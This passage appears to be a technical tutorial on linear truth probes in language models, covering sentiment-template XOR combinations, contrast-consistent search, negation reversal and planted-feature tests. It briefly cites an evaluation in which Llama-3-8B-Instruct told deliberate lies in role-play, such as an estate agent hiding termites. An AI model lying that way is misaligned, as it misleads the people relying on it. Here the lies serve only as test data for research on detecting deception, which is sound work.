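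The theorem is about loss, so it does not rule out the hand-picked line with 75% accuracy. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when true and false statements have equal means. For example, suppose three quarters of the true statements score 1, the rest score −3, and all false statements score 0. Both groups average 0, but the AUROC is 0.75. A logistic probe with the lowest possible loss on the same data gives every statement the same score, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

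The overall AUROC can also be 0.5 when true and false texts are well separated within subgroups, and the sentiment template is an extreme case. If each text is scored by its review's sentiment alone, every true text ending in "positive" outranks every false one, so the AUROC in that group is 1. Among texts ending in "negative", the ranking is fully reversed and the AUROC is 0. Comparisons across the two groups are all ties, which count as 0.5. The four kinds of comparison are equally common, so the overall AUROC is 0.5.

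He and colleagues saw a milder version of this in image models. For 85 pairs of face attributes, they transformed the activations so that the two classes of one attribute had equal means. In all four models they tested, they could still detect that attribute among images that had the same value of the other.

In practice, the two sample means never match exactly, so training accuracy can still be high. A held-out score near chance indicates that *w* = 0, if the score comes from a grouped split that keeps the two copies of each review together.

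### Sentiment is easy to read

There is good evidence that *u* is large. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, found that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of models and tasks, with positive text at one end and negative at the other. To test whether models use this direction, they removed the activations' component along it while a model classified film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. This eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy, which would reduce a model that was right 90% of the time to about 60%.

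Removing the direction at commas alone caused nearly half of the loss, or 36% of the above-chance accuracy. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have gathered sentiment there from earlier words. Tigges and colleagues call this the "summarization motif" and also found it at names and other punctuation. Truth probes usually read activations at the final full stop, which may well also contain a summary of the review's tone.

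*Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) describes a similar experiment, which removed a positive-to-negative axis from the activations of three language models. This lowered the accuracy of a sentiment classifier trained on the unaltered activations, whereas removing a random direction of matched size lowered it by at most 0.88 percentage points.

A single direction may not capture the whole representation of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) uses pairs of texts that describe the same event with opposite sentiment. It examines whether the difference between their activations includes, besides a part shared by all pairs, a part that changes with how the text expresses the sentiment. If it does, *u* for film reviews will differ from *u* for other kinds of text. The algebra within one dataset would still hold, but *u* measured on one dataset may not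 fit another.

### What contrast pairs do

Leaving out the noise, the two activations in a contrast pair are

h⁺ = s·u + v + s·w

h⁻ = s·u − v − s·w

and the difference is

h⁺ − h⁻ = 2v + 2s·w

The sentiment term *s*·*u* has cancelled. If half the reviews are positive, the average difference is 2*v*. Subtracting this average from each difference leaves 2*s*·*w*, which separates the reviews by sentiment because it is +2*w* for every positive review and −2*w* for every negative one.

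This is also the correct answer to the question, because the "positive" copy in each pair is true exactly when the review is positive. High accuracy on pairs is therefore not evidence that a probe has found truth in any wider sense.

Pairing helps a lot if *w* is small but nonzero. It does not help if *w* = 0, since only noise is left. Let *u* = (1, 0, 0), *v* = (0, 1, 0) and *w* = (0, 0, 0.1). In the original activations, the variance is 0.01 along the third coordinate and 1 along each of the others, so principal component analysis ranks the combination well below the review's sentiment and the answer word. In the centred differences, the first two coordinates are zero and the third is ±0.2, so the combination is the first component.

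This explains why ordinary principal component analysis on the differences within contrast pairs recovers nearly all of CCS's accuracy. Most of that accuracy comes from the pairs, and the CCS losses add little, which surprised some of the researchers who had hoped that CCS worked because of its logical constraint.

In this model, centring each half separately, as CCS does, leaves *s*·(*u* + *w*) and *s*·(*u* − *w*), so both halves still contain the review's sentiment. The consistency loss penalises the probe unless its scores on the two halves are opposite. A linear probe can only meet this condition if *q*·*u* = 0, which means it ignores the plain sentiment direction. Taking the difference within each pair has the same effect without any training.

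*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly describes the difference as a "knowledge" direction plus a syntactic direction, which centring removes. It also warns that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. On a sentiment template, that feature is 2*s*·*w*, and whether it counts as knowledge depends on what produces *w*.

### Do models encode such combinations?

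One might expect *w* to be close to zero unless the combination is useful to the model. Marks (2024) tested this in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, expecting that models do not encode arbitrary XORs. The test used 1,500 statements about cities and the negation of each. Half of these pairs had the prefix "Alice:" and the other half had "Bob:", as in "Alice: The city of Turin is not in Italy."

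Marks then trained linear probes on Llama-2-13B's layer 14 activations at the final full stop. Some probes predicted the name, the presence of "not" or the truth of the statement, and others predicted XORs of these features. One XOR was true when a text had either "Alice" or "not", but not both. The probe classified it almost perfectly, although it is hard to think of a reason for a model to represent it.

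In a second experiment, Marks centred the negated and the affirmative statements separately. Both groups then had the same mean, so by the theorem no linear probe could detect "not". Probes for the XOR of "Alice" and "not" still did well, as did probes for the XOR of "not" and truth. If *a* in the equation for *h* stands for "not" instead of the answer word, centring removes *a*·*v* and leaves *s*·*a*·*w*. The centring step of CCS works the same way, so it can remove the answer word as a feature but keep the word's combination with sentiment.

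The result also held when the name came at the end of the text, and when the texts were random passages followed by two arbitrary words. But the combination was much weaker than either of its parts. "Not" appeared along the first principal component and the name along the third, while their XOR became visible only from about the sixth component onwards.

A control on the copy of Llama-2-13B with shuffled weights showed that the combination depends on training. Probes could still detect the name and the word "not", because each word had its own fixed vector. But the probe for their XOR scored no higher than 75%, which the hand-picked line can also reach. Random non-linear layers alone therefore do not explain the near-perfect scores, at least in this architecture.

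The result was weaker for sentiment. A commenter in the same discussion added "Alice" or "Bob" to 100,000 Amazon reviews and probed a model that was not public. The probes were over 90% accurate for the name and for the sentiment, but their accuracy for the XOR of the two varied by layer and was at most 75%. The commenter had low confidence in this result. Both the model and the data differed from those in Marks's experiment, so we can't tell which difference mattered. Another participant reported that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% only in the last layer and at one point in training.

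These scores of 75% could come from something like the hand-picked line, with *w* = 0. But a logistic probe on balanced data would usually score closer to 50% in that case, so the scores could also reflect a real but noisy combination. The AUROC would help distinguish the two, because the hand-picked line has an AUROC of 0.5 on the four corners.

A large model can encode the XOR of two simple features even when the XOR has no obvious use, but this has not been shown for every model or every pair of features. A probe may therefore fail on a sentiment template because *w* is close to zero.

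### Where the combination could come from

If *w* is not zero, the model may have computed whether the answer fits the review, or *w* may be a by-product of something simpler. Several explanations have some support.

*The combination is useful to the model.* "Not" reverses the meaning of a claim, so combining it with other features could help predict the next words. A model might also compute many combinations in its early layers, before it has enough information to determine which ones later layers will need. This could explain combinations with no apparent purpose, but it is hard to test without knowing which ones the later layers use.

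*The features interfere with each other.* The model may encode sentiment slightly differently after "positive" than after "negative", for instance because some attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, carry both features and have to divide their capacity. Rewriting the equation as

h = s·(u + a·w) + a·v + noise

shows that this is the same thing as a non-zero *w*. The sentiment vector is *u* + *w* with one answer word and *u* − *w* with the other, and a small systematic difference is all that a probe needs. On this account *w* should be small, in line with the late principal components in Marks's data.

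*Other features contain part of it.* A model may well represent "first name Michael and last name Jordan" as a feature of its own, because it identifies a person. For two features A and B with values 0 and 1,

XOR = A + B − 2 × (A and B)

so a probe that can read A, B and "A and B" can also read their XOR. A single feature for "Alice and not" seems unlikely. But there may be many features that correlate weakly with this combination, and a probe could add them up. Marks gave this explanation the most weight, while noting that the near-perfect accuracy would require either a great many such features or a few with very little noise.

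Models such as Llama rescale the residual stream vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that this normalisation is what makes truth linearly readable in their small transformer. Before normalisation, the activation is the sum of one term for the subject and one for the attribute. For example, France with Paris and Italy with Rome are true pairs, and swapping the cities gives two false pairs. The activations of the true pairs add up to the same vector as those of the false pairs, so no linear boundary can separate the two sets. In the trained version of their model, probes also did no better than guessing before normalisation, and separation appeared only after it.

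A small example shows how rescaling can do this. Let *h* = (*s* − *a*, 1). True texts have *s* = *a* and lie at (0, 1), while false ones lie at (2, 1) and (−2, 1). Both groups have the mean (0, 1), so a linear probe fails. Dividing each vector by its length leaves the true texts at (0, 1) but moves the false ones to (0.89, 0.45) and (−0.89, 0.45), so a threshold on the second coordinate separates the two groups.

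In general, the squared length of *s*·*u* + *a*·*v* is

|u|² + |v|² + 2s·a·(u·v)

This depends on truth whenever *u* and *v* are not at right angles, which seems likely for sentiment templates because the answer words "positive" and "negative" carry sentiment themselves. The model would then separate true and false answers to some extent without a component that judges whether they are true. The shuffled-weights control also fits this explanation, because random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly at right angles, so normalisation would have little effect in a shuffled model. No experiment has yet measured how much of *w* arises this way in a large model, and Ravfogel and colleagues present their small transformer as a proof of concept.

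### The objection to film-review templates

Marks's results suggest that CCS could succeed on film reviews by combining sentiment words with the answer word. A text that contains "great" and ends in "positive" is probably true, as is one that lacks "great" and ends in "negative". If a model encodes the XOR of "great" and "positive", and does the same for "awesome" and other such words, a linear probe can combine these features into a good classifier even if the model doesn't represent whether the whole statement is correct.

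To see how far this goes, write *g*₁, *g*₂ and so on for the presence (+1) or absence (−1) of particular words in the review. A probe that adds up their combinations with the answer word computes

c₁·g₁·a + c₂·g₂·a + … = a × (c₁·g₁ + c₂·g₂ + …)

The sum in brackets is a standard word-count classifier for sentiment, and multiplying it by *a* turns its prediction of sentiment into a prediction of truth. Word counts classify many reviews correctly, so this probe would too. It would fail on "not great at all", or on a review that praises the book and criticizes the film.

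The objection is most plausible for the smaller models in the original CCS experiments. Marks doubted that those models could follow such prompts. It is less convincing for recent models, which can clearly classify reviews, but a probe may still use the word pairs if they are easier to detect in the activations than the model's judgement. The templates also use "true" in more than one sense. One applies it to a claim about the review's sentiment, and another to the correctness of an answer to a question. A model might represent these two senses separately, and a probe trained on both would then learn a direction that is a compromise between them.

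Whether a plain factual statement like "Paris is in France" is true also depends on two parts together, the city and the country. But there are many cities and countries, and a model has to have learned which cities are in which countries. A sentiment template has only two tones and two answer words, so a single feature that combines tone and answer word is enough to determine the label.

### Measuring the combination

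To check a dataset, sort the statements into the four cells and average the activations in each. Write *m*(*s*, *a*) for these averages. The three vectors are then

u = ¼ [m(+,+) + m(+,−) − m(−,+) − m(−,−)]

v = ¼ [m(+,+) − m(+,−) + m(−,+) − m(−,−)]

w = ¼ [m(+,+) − m(+,−) − m(−,+) + m(−,−)]

These formulas work even if the cells have different sizes, because each cell has its own average. Printing the four counts is still useful, since a probe can score above chance with *w* = 0 when the cells are unequal.

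The estimate of *w* will never be exactly zero. If the noise is independent between statements and its variance summed over all coordinates is τ², then with *n* statements per cell, noise alone gives *w* a length of about τ/(2√n). For τ = 10 and *n* = 400 this is 0.25, so a measured length of 0.3 would be little evidence that the true *w* is nonzero, while a length of 1 would be clear evidence. With contrast pairs, the noise in the two copies is not independent, so a better baseline is to shuffle the sentiment labels among the reviews, keeping each pair together, and recompute *w* many times.

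Next, train three probes on the same activations and the same grouped split, one each for *s*, *a* and *s*·*a*.

| s | a | s·a | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Near 50% | Little or no linear combination at this layer; truth is not linearly readable here |
| High | High | 60–75% | A weak combination, unequal cells or a line that gives up one cell; check the AUROC and the counts |
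| High | High | Well above 75% | The activations encode the combination, though not necessarily as truth |
| Near 50% | High | Near 50% | The review's sentiment has not reached this token, or the model cannot judge it |
| High | Near 50% | Near 50% | The probe may be reading a token before the answer word |

A probe needs much larger weights to use a short vector *w* than a long vector *u*, so it is worth lowering the penalty on the weights before concluding that *w* is zero.

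*Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) found the same imbalance in a small network trained to compute "A and B" for every pair among 100 inputs. For any two inputs, the neurons fell into four classes, depending on whether they gave each input a positive or negative weight. A linear readout could combine the four classes to recover either a single input or the XOR of the two, but the XOR needed weights about 2.4 times as large overall. With a typical penalty on large weights, a probe would therefore favour the single feature when both fit the training data.

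It also helps to repeat the three probes at every layer. The model can only combine sentiment with the answer word at that word or later, and only after information about the review has reached that position, so *s*·*a* should become readable in later layers than *s* and *a*. If *s*·*a* isn't readable at any layer, a non-linear probe, or a separate linear probe for each answer word, will usually restore high accuracy. But such a probe can compute the product from the sentiment and the answer word, so its success isn't evidence that the model has compared them.

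## Check whether negation reverses the probe

For plain factual statements, unlike those in a sentiment template, the label is not a combination of two features, and a linear probe usually separates true from false. But the same probe can get negated statements backwards, because it has learned a combination of truth and polarity instead of truth alone. This combination matches truth when every training statement is affirmative, so the problem doesn't show up in the training data.

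### Early tests on negated statements

In an early case from 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained nonlinear probes, neural networks with four layers, on activations from OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta. Their 6,084 statements covered six topics: animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, scientific facts and inventions. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth to check whether it generalized beyond its training topics. Accuracy was good, but few of the statements contained a negation.

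In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt the probe on the 60-layer LLaMA-30b and added 10,000 statements about capitals. They then negated some of the statements about facts and companies, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the negated statements were true. For each dataset and layer, they trained ten probes and kept the most accurate.

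| Test statements | Training statements | Layer 60 | Layer 56 | Layer 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | Other topics, affirmative | 82.6% | 82.1% | 81.0% |
| Negated facts | Other topics, affirmative | 40.8% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Negated facts | All topics, plus negated companies | 52.6% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| Companies | Other topics, affirmative | 72.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% |
| Negated companies | Other topics, affirmative | 55.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
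| Negated companies | All topics, plus negated facts | 56.7% | 62.9% | 59.6% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned some other feature that correlates with truth in the training data. One feature they suggest is being both true and free of negation. But a probe for that feature would call every negated statement false and be right about half the time. To score 37%, a probe must track a feature that tends to be high for false negated statements and low for true ones.

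The small improvement from adding negations is weaker evidence against the probes than it seems. The 550 negated company statements were only about 3% of the training data. The training data also contained the affirmative version of every test statement, with the opposite label, which can lower the score just as a random split of the city data can.

### How the axes turn from layer to layer

Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for the city statements and for their negations, and compared the axes along which true and false statements separated. In the early layers of Llama-2-13B, the two axes pointed in opposite directions. In later layers they became perpendicular, and in still later layers they pointed in the same direction.

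Their suggested explanation is that early layers represent something like a close association between the city and the country. This matches truth in affirmative statements and is its opposite in negated ones:

| Statement | Truth | City and country match |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France. | True | Yes |
| Paris is in Australia. | False | No |
| Paris is not in France. | False | Yes |
| Paris is not in Australia. | True | No |

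Later layers would then compute something more abstract that goes together with truth in all four rows.

Marks and Tegmark considered three hypotheses for why the axes differ between datasets. The model might have no truth direction, only narrower features such as the association between a Spanish word and its translation. It might represent truth separately for each kind of statement. Or it might represent truth in general, alongside other features whose correlation with truth varies between datasets. They call this third hypothesis "misalignment from correlational inconsistency".

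The transfer results are hard to explain under the first hypothesis. In LLaMA-13B, an earlier model of the same size, probes trained only on number comparisons classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with at least 92% accuracy, regardless of training method. A feature for the size of a number would not help classify those statements.

If the third hypothesis is right, training on statements together with their opposites should give a better direction, because the match between city and country no longer correlates with truth. Marks and Tegmark tested this in LLaMA-13B with their Spanish vocabulary experiment. They added each direction to the activations for false statements and subtracted it from the activations for true ones. A value of 1 means the model's verdict switched fully, and a value above 1 means the intervention overshot.

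| Direction found on | Method | False to true | True to false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | Difference of means | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and their negations | Difference of means | 0.95 | 1.41 |

The effect grew in all four comparisons. With the strongest direction, the model's average answer for true statements went from "TRUE" with 77% probability to "FALSE" with 92%. The combined training set is also twice as large, which may explain part of the increase. But negated statements about cities have little to do with affirmative statements about Spanish, so the increase fits the idea that adding the negated statements helps remove a confounder.

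### A general direction and one that flips

Bürger and colleagues turned this idea into a formula. Let *t* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation as

h = m + t·g + t·p·q

where *m* is the average activation for that topic and polarity. The vector *g* is the general truth direction, which points from false to true whatever the polarity. The vector *q* points from false to true in affirmative statements and from true to false in negated ones. In the city data, *t*·*p* is +1 exactly when the city and country match, so *q* may well be the direction of that association.

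This is the formula for the sentiment template again, with truth in place of the review's tone and polarity in place of the answer word. There, the combination was the label and the probe needed it. Here it is the confounder. (In this section *q* is a direction in the activations, and *w* stands for the weights of a probe.)

To estimate *g* and *q*, Bürger and colleagues took equal numbers of statements from six topics, in affirmative and negated form, and subtracted the mean of each dataset. They then chose the two vectors that minimise the squared error of the formula. If true and false statements are equally common in every dataset, the solution is

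g = ¼ [(A₊ − A₋) + (N₊ − N₋)]

q = ¼ [(A₊ − A₋) − (N₊ − N₋)]

where *A* stands for the mean of affirmative statements, *N* for the mean of negated ones, and the subscript shows whether they are true or false.

On topics left out of training, *g* separated true from false in Llama-3-8B with an AUROC close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. For *q*, the AUROC was close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. In a principal component analysis of the average activations for true and false statements in each dataset, the first two components explained over 60% of the variance and pointed almost exactly along *g* and *q*. The same two components explained only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations, so most of the variation between statements is unrelated to truth.

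Any two separation vectors, one for affirmative statements and one for negated statements, can be written as *g* + *q* and *g* − *q*. Other kinds of statement are therefore needed to tell whether *g* is a general truth direction or whether affirmative and negated statements have separate ones. Bürger and colleagues found that true and false comparisons such as "Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven" separate along *g* but not along *q*. Conjunctions, disjunctions and German translations also separate along *g*, although none of them were in the training data. These results favour a general direction, at least for simple facts.

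#### What remains after removing both directions

Bürger and colleagues then removed the components along *g* and *q* from the training activations. True and false city statements were still linearly separable, but a direction learned from city statements and their negations no longer worked on other topics, so the remaining signal must be specific to the topic.

When Bürger and colleagues added conjunctions to the training data, the new direction did work on conjunctions and disjunctions about other topics. So the activations contain further linear structure related to truth, and they claim only that truth takes up at least two dimensions. A probe trained on a single topic can also rely on structure specific to that topic, so it helps to train on several topics as well as both polarities.

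#### A classifier built on the general direction

Statements of different polarity need slightly different thresholds, even along *g*. Bürger and colleagues therefore built a classifier, called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), in four steps:

1. Estimate *g* by least squares.
2. Find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements, using logistic regression.
3. Project each activation onto these two directions, which leaves two numbers.
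4. Fit a logistic regression to the two numbers.

They compared it with three other probes, all trained on affirmative and negated statements. One test used topics left out of training. The other used 49 clear lies and 55 clearly honest answers from role-play, in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct played, for example, an estate agent with a reason to hide termites.

| Test | TTPD | Logistic regression | Difference of means | CCS |
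|---|---|---|---|---|
| New topics | 93.9% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 84.8% |
| Lies in role-play | 93.8% | 79% | 90.5% | 73% |

On new topics, ordinary logistic regression did as well as TTPD, so training on both polarities seems to matter more there than the choice of method. Methods that find the direction before the threshold did better in the role-play tests. Logistic regression's accuracy also varied by about 8 percentage points between random samples of the training data, compared with 1.5 for TTPD.

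### Deriving the reversal

The formula explains why a probe trained on affirmative statements can rank negated ones backwards. With *p* = +1, true statements have the average activation *m* + *g* + *q* and false ones *m* − *g* − *q*. A difference-of-means probe therefore has weights proportional to

w = g + q

Negated statements have *p* = −1, so their true and false averages differ by 2(*g* − *q*). The gap between their average scores is

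2(g + q)·(g − q) = 2(|g|² − |q|²)

The terms in *g*·*q* cancel, so this holds whether or not the two directions are at right angles. The probe ranks negated statements mostly correctly if *g* is longer than *q*, and mostly backwards if *q* is longer. If the lengths are equal, there is no gap and the probe performs at chance.

For example, let *g* have length 1 and *q* length 1.2. Then |*g*|² − |*q*|² = 1 − 1.44 = −0.44, so the probe is reversed on negated statements. The amount of noise determines how far the AUROC falls below 0.5. Suppose *g* and *q* are at right angles and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 in every direction. The AUROC is then 0.99 on affirmative statements and 0.35 on negated ones. With a standard deviation of 0.25, it is almost exactly 1 on affirmative statements and 0.06 on negated ones. The AUROC on negated statements can therefore be near 0 even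 when *q* is only a little longer than *g*, if the noise is small.

The same two lengths also account for the turning axes in Llama-2-13B. If *g* and *q* are at right angles, the angle between the affirmative and the negated axis is

2 × arctan(|q| / |g|)

This angle is close to 180° when *q* is much longer than *g*, exactly 90° when they are equally long, and close to 0° when *q* is much shorter. The opposed, perpendicular and aligned axes that Marks and Tegmark saw could all come from *g* growing relative to *q*.

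#### How many negations are enough

Suppose a share *f* of the training statements are negated, with half of each polarity true. The difference-of-means weights become proportional to

w = g + (1 − 2f)·q

At *f* = ½ the second term disappears. If *g* and *q* are at right angles and have lengths 1 and 1.2, a difference-of-means probe is reversed on negated statements until *f* exceeds about 15%. It would therefore still be reversed at *f* = 3%, the share of negated statements in Levinstein and Herrmann's training data. Their probe was a non-linear network and could in principle have learned to treat negated statements differently, so the calculation applies to it only loosely.

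Removing *q* is a disadvantage if the probe will only see affirmative statements. In the example, half the distance between true and false affirmative statements along the probe's direction falls from 1.56 to 1. This disadvantage also appears in practice. For Llama-2-13B, a probe trained on cities alone did better on affirmative Spanish vocabulary than one trained on cities and their negations.

### Any feature that never varies in training

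The derivation also applies to any other feature *b* that has values +1 and −1 and is the same in every training statement. For example, *b* could indicate whether a text is a film review or a product review, or whether "Alice:" or "Bob:" comes before a statement. If the activations contain a term *t*·*b*·*q*, the probe again learns *g* + *q*, and the signal on texts with the other value of *b* is again |*g*|² − |*q*|².

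Here *b* never varies, so it has no correlation with truth, unlike a feature such as the word "China" that correlates with truth in the training data. Neither balancing the labels nor using a held-out test set from the same source helps.

Taken literally, the argument implies that probes should fail far more often than anyone observes. Llama-2-13B encodes combinations of features as arbitrary as "Alice" with "not". If all such combinations were as long as *g*, changing any one of these features would reduce every probe to chance accuracy. But a probe trained on city statements that begin with "Alice:" works well on those that begin with "Bob:".

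The most plausible reply is that basic features are more prominent than combinations of them. A combination that arises by accident should be weak, and a model gains little by devoting much capacity to one it rarely uses. The signal depends on squared lengths, so weak combinations reduce it only slightly. If *q* is a fifth as long as *g*, the signal on the new data is 96% of |*g*|², and if *q* is a tenth as long, the signal is 99%.

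Small losses can add up, though. If the new data differ from the training data in many features, each with its own combination at right angles to the others, the signal is |*g*|² minus the sum of the combinations' squared lengths. A hundred combinations, each a tenth as long as *g*, would reduce the signal to zero. This may be partly why probes tend to get steadily worse as the test data become less like the training data.

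Negation is much worse for the probe than a name, probably because the combination of truth and polarity is the more basic feature here. The model can recognise that Paris goes with France without taking the word "not" into account, but it needs both the association and the "not" to judge a negated statement. If so, *q* should be longer than *g* in the early layers, and *g* should overtake it later.

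One can still treat this as an ordinary spurious correlation, since *t* and *t*·*b* are identical throughout the training data. The usual remedy is to vary *b*, but nobody can vary every feature that a model represents, let alone every combination. A practical alternative is to vary the features most likely to interact strongly with truth, starting with polarity.

### Newer tests of transfer

Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variance each direction explains at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, *q* explained about 38% and *g* about 10%. At layer 12, the layer that Bürger and colleagues used for Llama-3-8B, each explained about 33%. In the middle layers, *q*'s share declined and *g* became the dominant direction.

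If *g* and *q* are at right angles, these shares are proportional to the squared lengths of the two vectors. The formula then predicts that the probe will be reversed at layer 7, near chance at layer 12 and working in later layers. This fits the city probe, which reverses in layers 4 to 10 and recovers after that.

Strictly speaking, early probes capture the combination of sentence polarity and truth, though Poulis and colleagues say they mainly capture polarity. A probe for polarity alone would give all affirmative statements about the same score, so it could not separate the true ones from the false. Poulis and colleagues also conclude that the two-dimensional structure is a stage in the model's processing and not a universal property of truth directions. That seems right for *q*, which is present at some layers and absent at others, but it is not evidence against *g*.

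*Probing the Geometry of Truth* compares models instead of layers. It trains four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tests them on the negations.

| Model | Topics with AUROC above 0.5 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and instruct | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, instruct | 6 of 6 |

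The threshold of 0.5 is low, but by the formula, it tests whether *g* is longer than *q* for a difference-of-means probe. The study argues from the pattern that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that Levinstein and Herrmann were wrong to blame the probes.

The dispute is partly about wording, since the model determines the lengths of *g* and *q*, while the training data determine whether the probe includes *q*. The evidence on capability is also mixed. The study used one layer per model, and the lengths change quickly with depth. In Garg's list of published accuracies, Llama-2-70B does much worse on negated cities than Llama-2-13B.

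Conjunctions and disjunctions cause probes less trouble than negation does. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* found that in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on single affirmative and negated statements transferred to conjunctions and disjunctions, though less well to disjunctions on three topics. Bürger and colleagues found that adding negated statements to the training data helped separate true conjunctions and disjunctions from false ones, and that also adding conjunctions and disjunctions improved the separation little further.

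### Report each polarity separately

A single accuracy score can hide a reversal when the test set mixes affirmative and negated statements. With equal numbers of each, a probe that is right on every affirmative statement and wrong on every negated one scores 50%, the same as random guessing. A score of 75% on the same set could mean 75% on both types, or 100% on one and 50% on the other.

The overall AUROC can also understate how well a probe works. Suppose the probe ranks statements perfectly within each polarity, but scores every affirmative statement above every negated one. True negated statements then rank below false affirmative ones, which lowers the overall AUROC to 0.75. With a separate threshold for each polarity, the same direction still separates true statements from false ones.

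The check therefore needs the accuracy and AUROC at each layer, computed separately for affirmative and negated statements. The check is worth running twice on the same grouped split, once with a probe trained only on affirmative statements, to see how strong *q* is, and once with a probe trained on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements.

| AUROC, affirmative | AUROC, negated | Likely cause | Next step |
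|---|---|---|---|
| High | High, but low accuracy on one or both | The threshold does not fit | Fit a threshold for each polarity |
| High | Well below 0.5 | *q* is longer than *g* at this layer | Add negations to training; try later layers |
| High | Near 0.5 | *g* and *q* are about equally long, or the model cannot judge negated statements | Train a probe on negated statements alone; question the model |
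| High | High, with good accuracy on both | No reversal on this topic | Repeat on topics left out of training |

The pattern in the first row is common. Of the 1,496 city statements, TTPD misclassified about 200, all of them false, even though *g* perfectly separated the true statements from the false ones.

You can check whether *q* is longer than *g* without training a probe. For affirmative statements about half of the cities, you subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones, then do the same for negated statements about the other half. The dot product of the two differences estimates 4(|*g*|² − |*q*|²). Using different cities for each difference keeps chance features of particular cities from affecting both.

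A probe may be near chance on negated statements because the model itself handles negation poorly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. They completed at least 88.7% of affirmative prompts correctly but did far worse on negated ones, even though their sensitivity to the negation was above 95%. The word "not" usually seems to affect the output, but often without changing the answer. If a model also gives wrong answers to direct questions about the negated statements, those statements are a poor test of whether the probe detects truth.

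## Check what an unsupervised probe has found

A probe trained with labels can learn a combination of truth and polarity because the two coincide in its training data. A probe trained without labels can also divide the examples by a feature unrelated to truth. The loss in contrast-consistent search (CCS), which is meant to prevent this, is low only if the two halves of each contrast pair get opposite, confident scores. A probe can satisfy this condition with any yes-no feature of the questions, although Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than truth would satisfy it.

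### Low loss does not identify truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For their first theorem, take any feature *f* that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether a film review mentions a dog. Define a probe by p⁺ = f and p⁻ = 1 − f. Then

consistency loss = [f − (1 − (1 − f))]² = 0

confidence loss = [min(f, 1 − f)]² = 0

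The second line holds because one of *f* and 1 − *f* is always 0. The combined probability, ½[p⁺ + (1 − p⁻)], equals *f*. The probe therefore labels a review "positive" exactly when it mentions a dog, and no probe has a lower loss.

The second theorem covers probes with less extreme outputs. Given any probe and any other way of sorting the questions into two groups, we can replace each of the probe's probabilities with one minus that probability wherever its answers disagree with the sorting. A pair with p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 then gets 0.1 and 0.8, so the combined probability drops from 0.85 to 0.15 and the answer flips, but the consistency loss stays at 0.01.

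The original confidence loss would fall from 0.04 to 0.01, because probabilities near 0 lower it but probabilities near 1 do not. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by squaring the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.01 both before and after the change. Swapping the two probabilities instead would leave the original loss unchanged. So for any probe and any way of sorting the questions, there is a probe with the same loss that sorts them that way.

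The theorems show only that such probes exist as functions from texts to probabilities, not that a linear probe can compute these functions from a model's activations or that training would find them. If a model doesn't encode whether a review mentions a dog, no linear probe will detect the mention in new reviews.

This limit matters less on a small training set, where a linear probe can fit almost any labelling. Each contrast pair uses two of the probe's parameters, one for each half, so 5,120 coordinates in general position are enough for about 2,560 pairs if the two groups are the same size. Scaling up the weights then brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero. Even a low loss on held-out pairs doesn't show which feature the probe uses.

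*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) reports many mutually orthogonal linear probes that have low loss and high accuracy. It recommends using more data or stronger regularisation than the original CCS experiments did.

### Experiments with planted features

Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the prompts and checked whether the probes picked them up. They used Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, T5-11B, and an instruction-tuned version of T5-11B. The tasks were to classify the sentiment of film reviews, answer yes-no questions about a passage, and identify the topics of encyclopedia texts.

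They trained CCS from 50 random starting points and compared it with two simpler methods, both applied to the differences within contrast pairs. One was principal component analysis, which had already recovered nearly all of CCS's accuracy in the original data. The other was k-means, which splits the differences into two groups by assigning each to the nearer of two centres, moving each centre to the mean of its group, and repeating.

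#### "Banana" and "Shed"

In the first experiment, both texts in each contrast pair ended with the same extra word, which was "Banana" for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the rest. All three methods classified the reviews well on Chinchilla without the extra words, but their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the same as guessing, when the words were added. Principal component analysis and k-means instead predicted the extra word with high accuracy. So did many of the 50 CCS probes, some of them perfectly, but others did not, even though the probes differed only in their starting point.

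Logistic regression with labels still worked, so the sentiment was still linearly readable, but it was less prominent than the extra word. On the encyclopedia topics, the two simpler methods still found the correct answers in Chinchilla, while CCS sometimes found the answers and sometimes the extra word. The instruction-tuned T5 model was also more resistant to the extra word.

#### Alice's opinion

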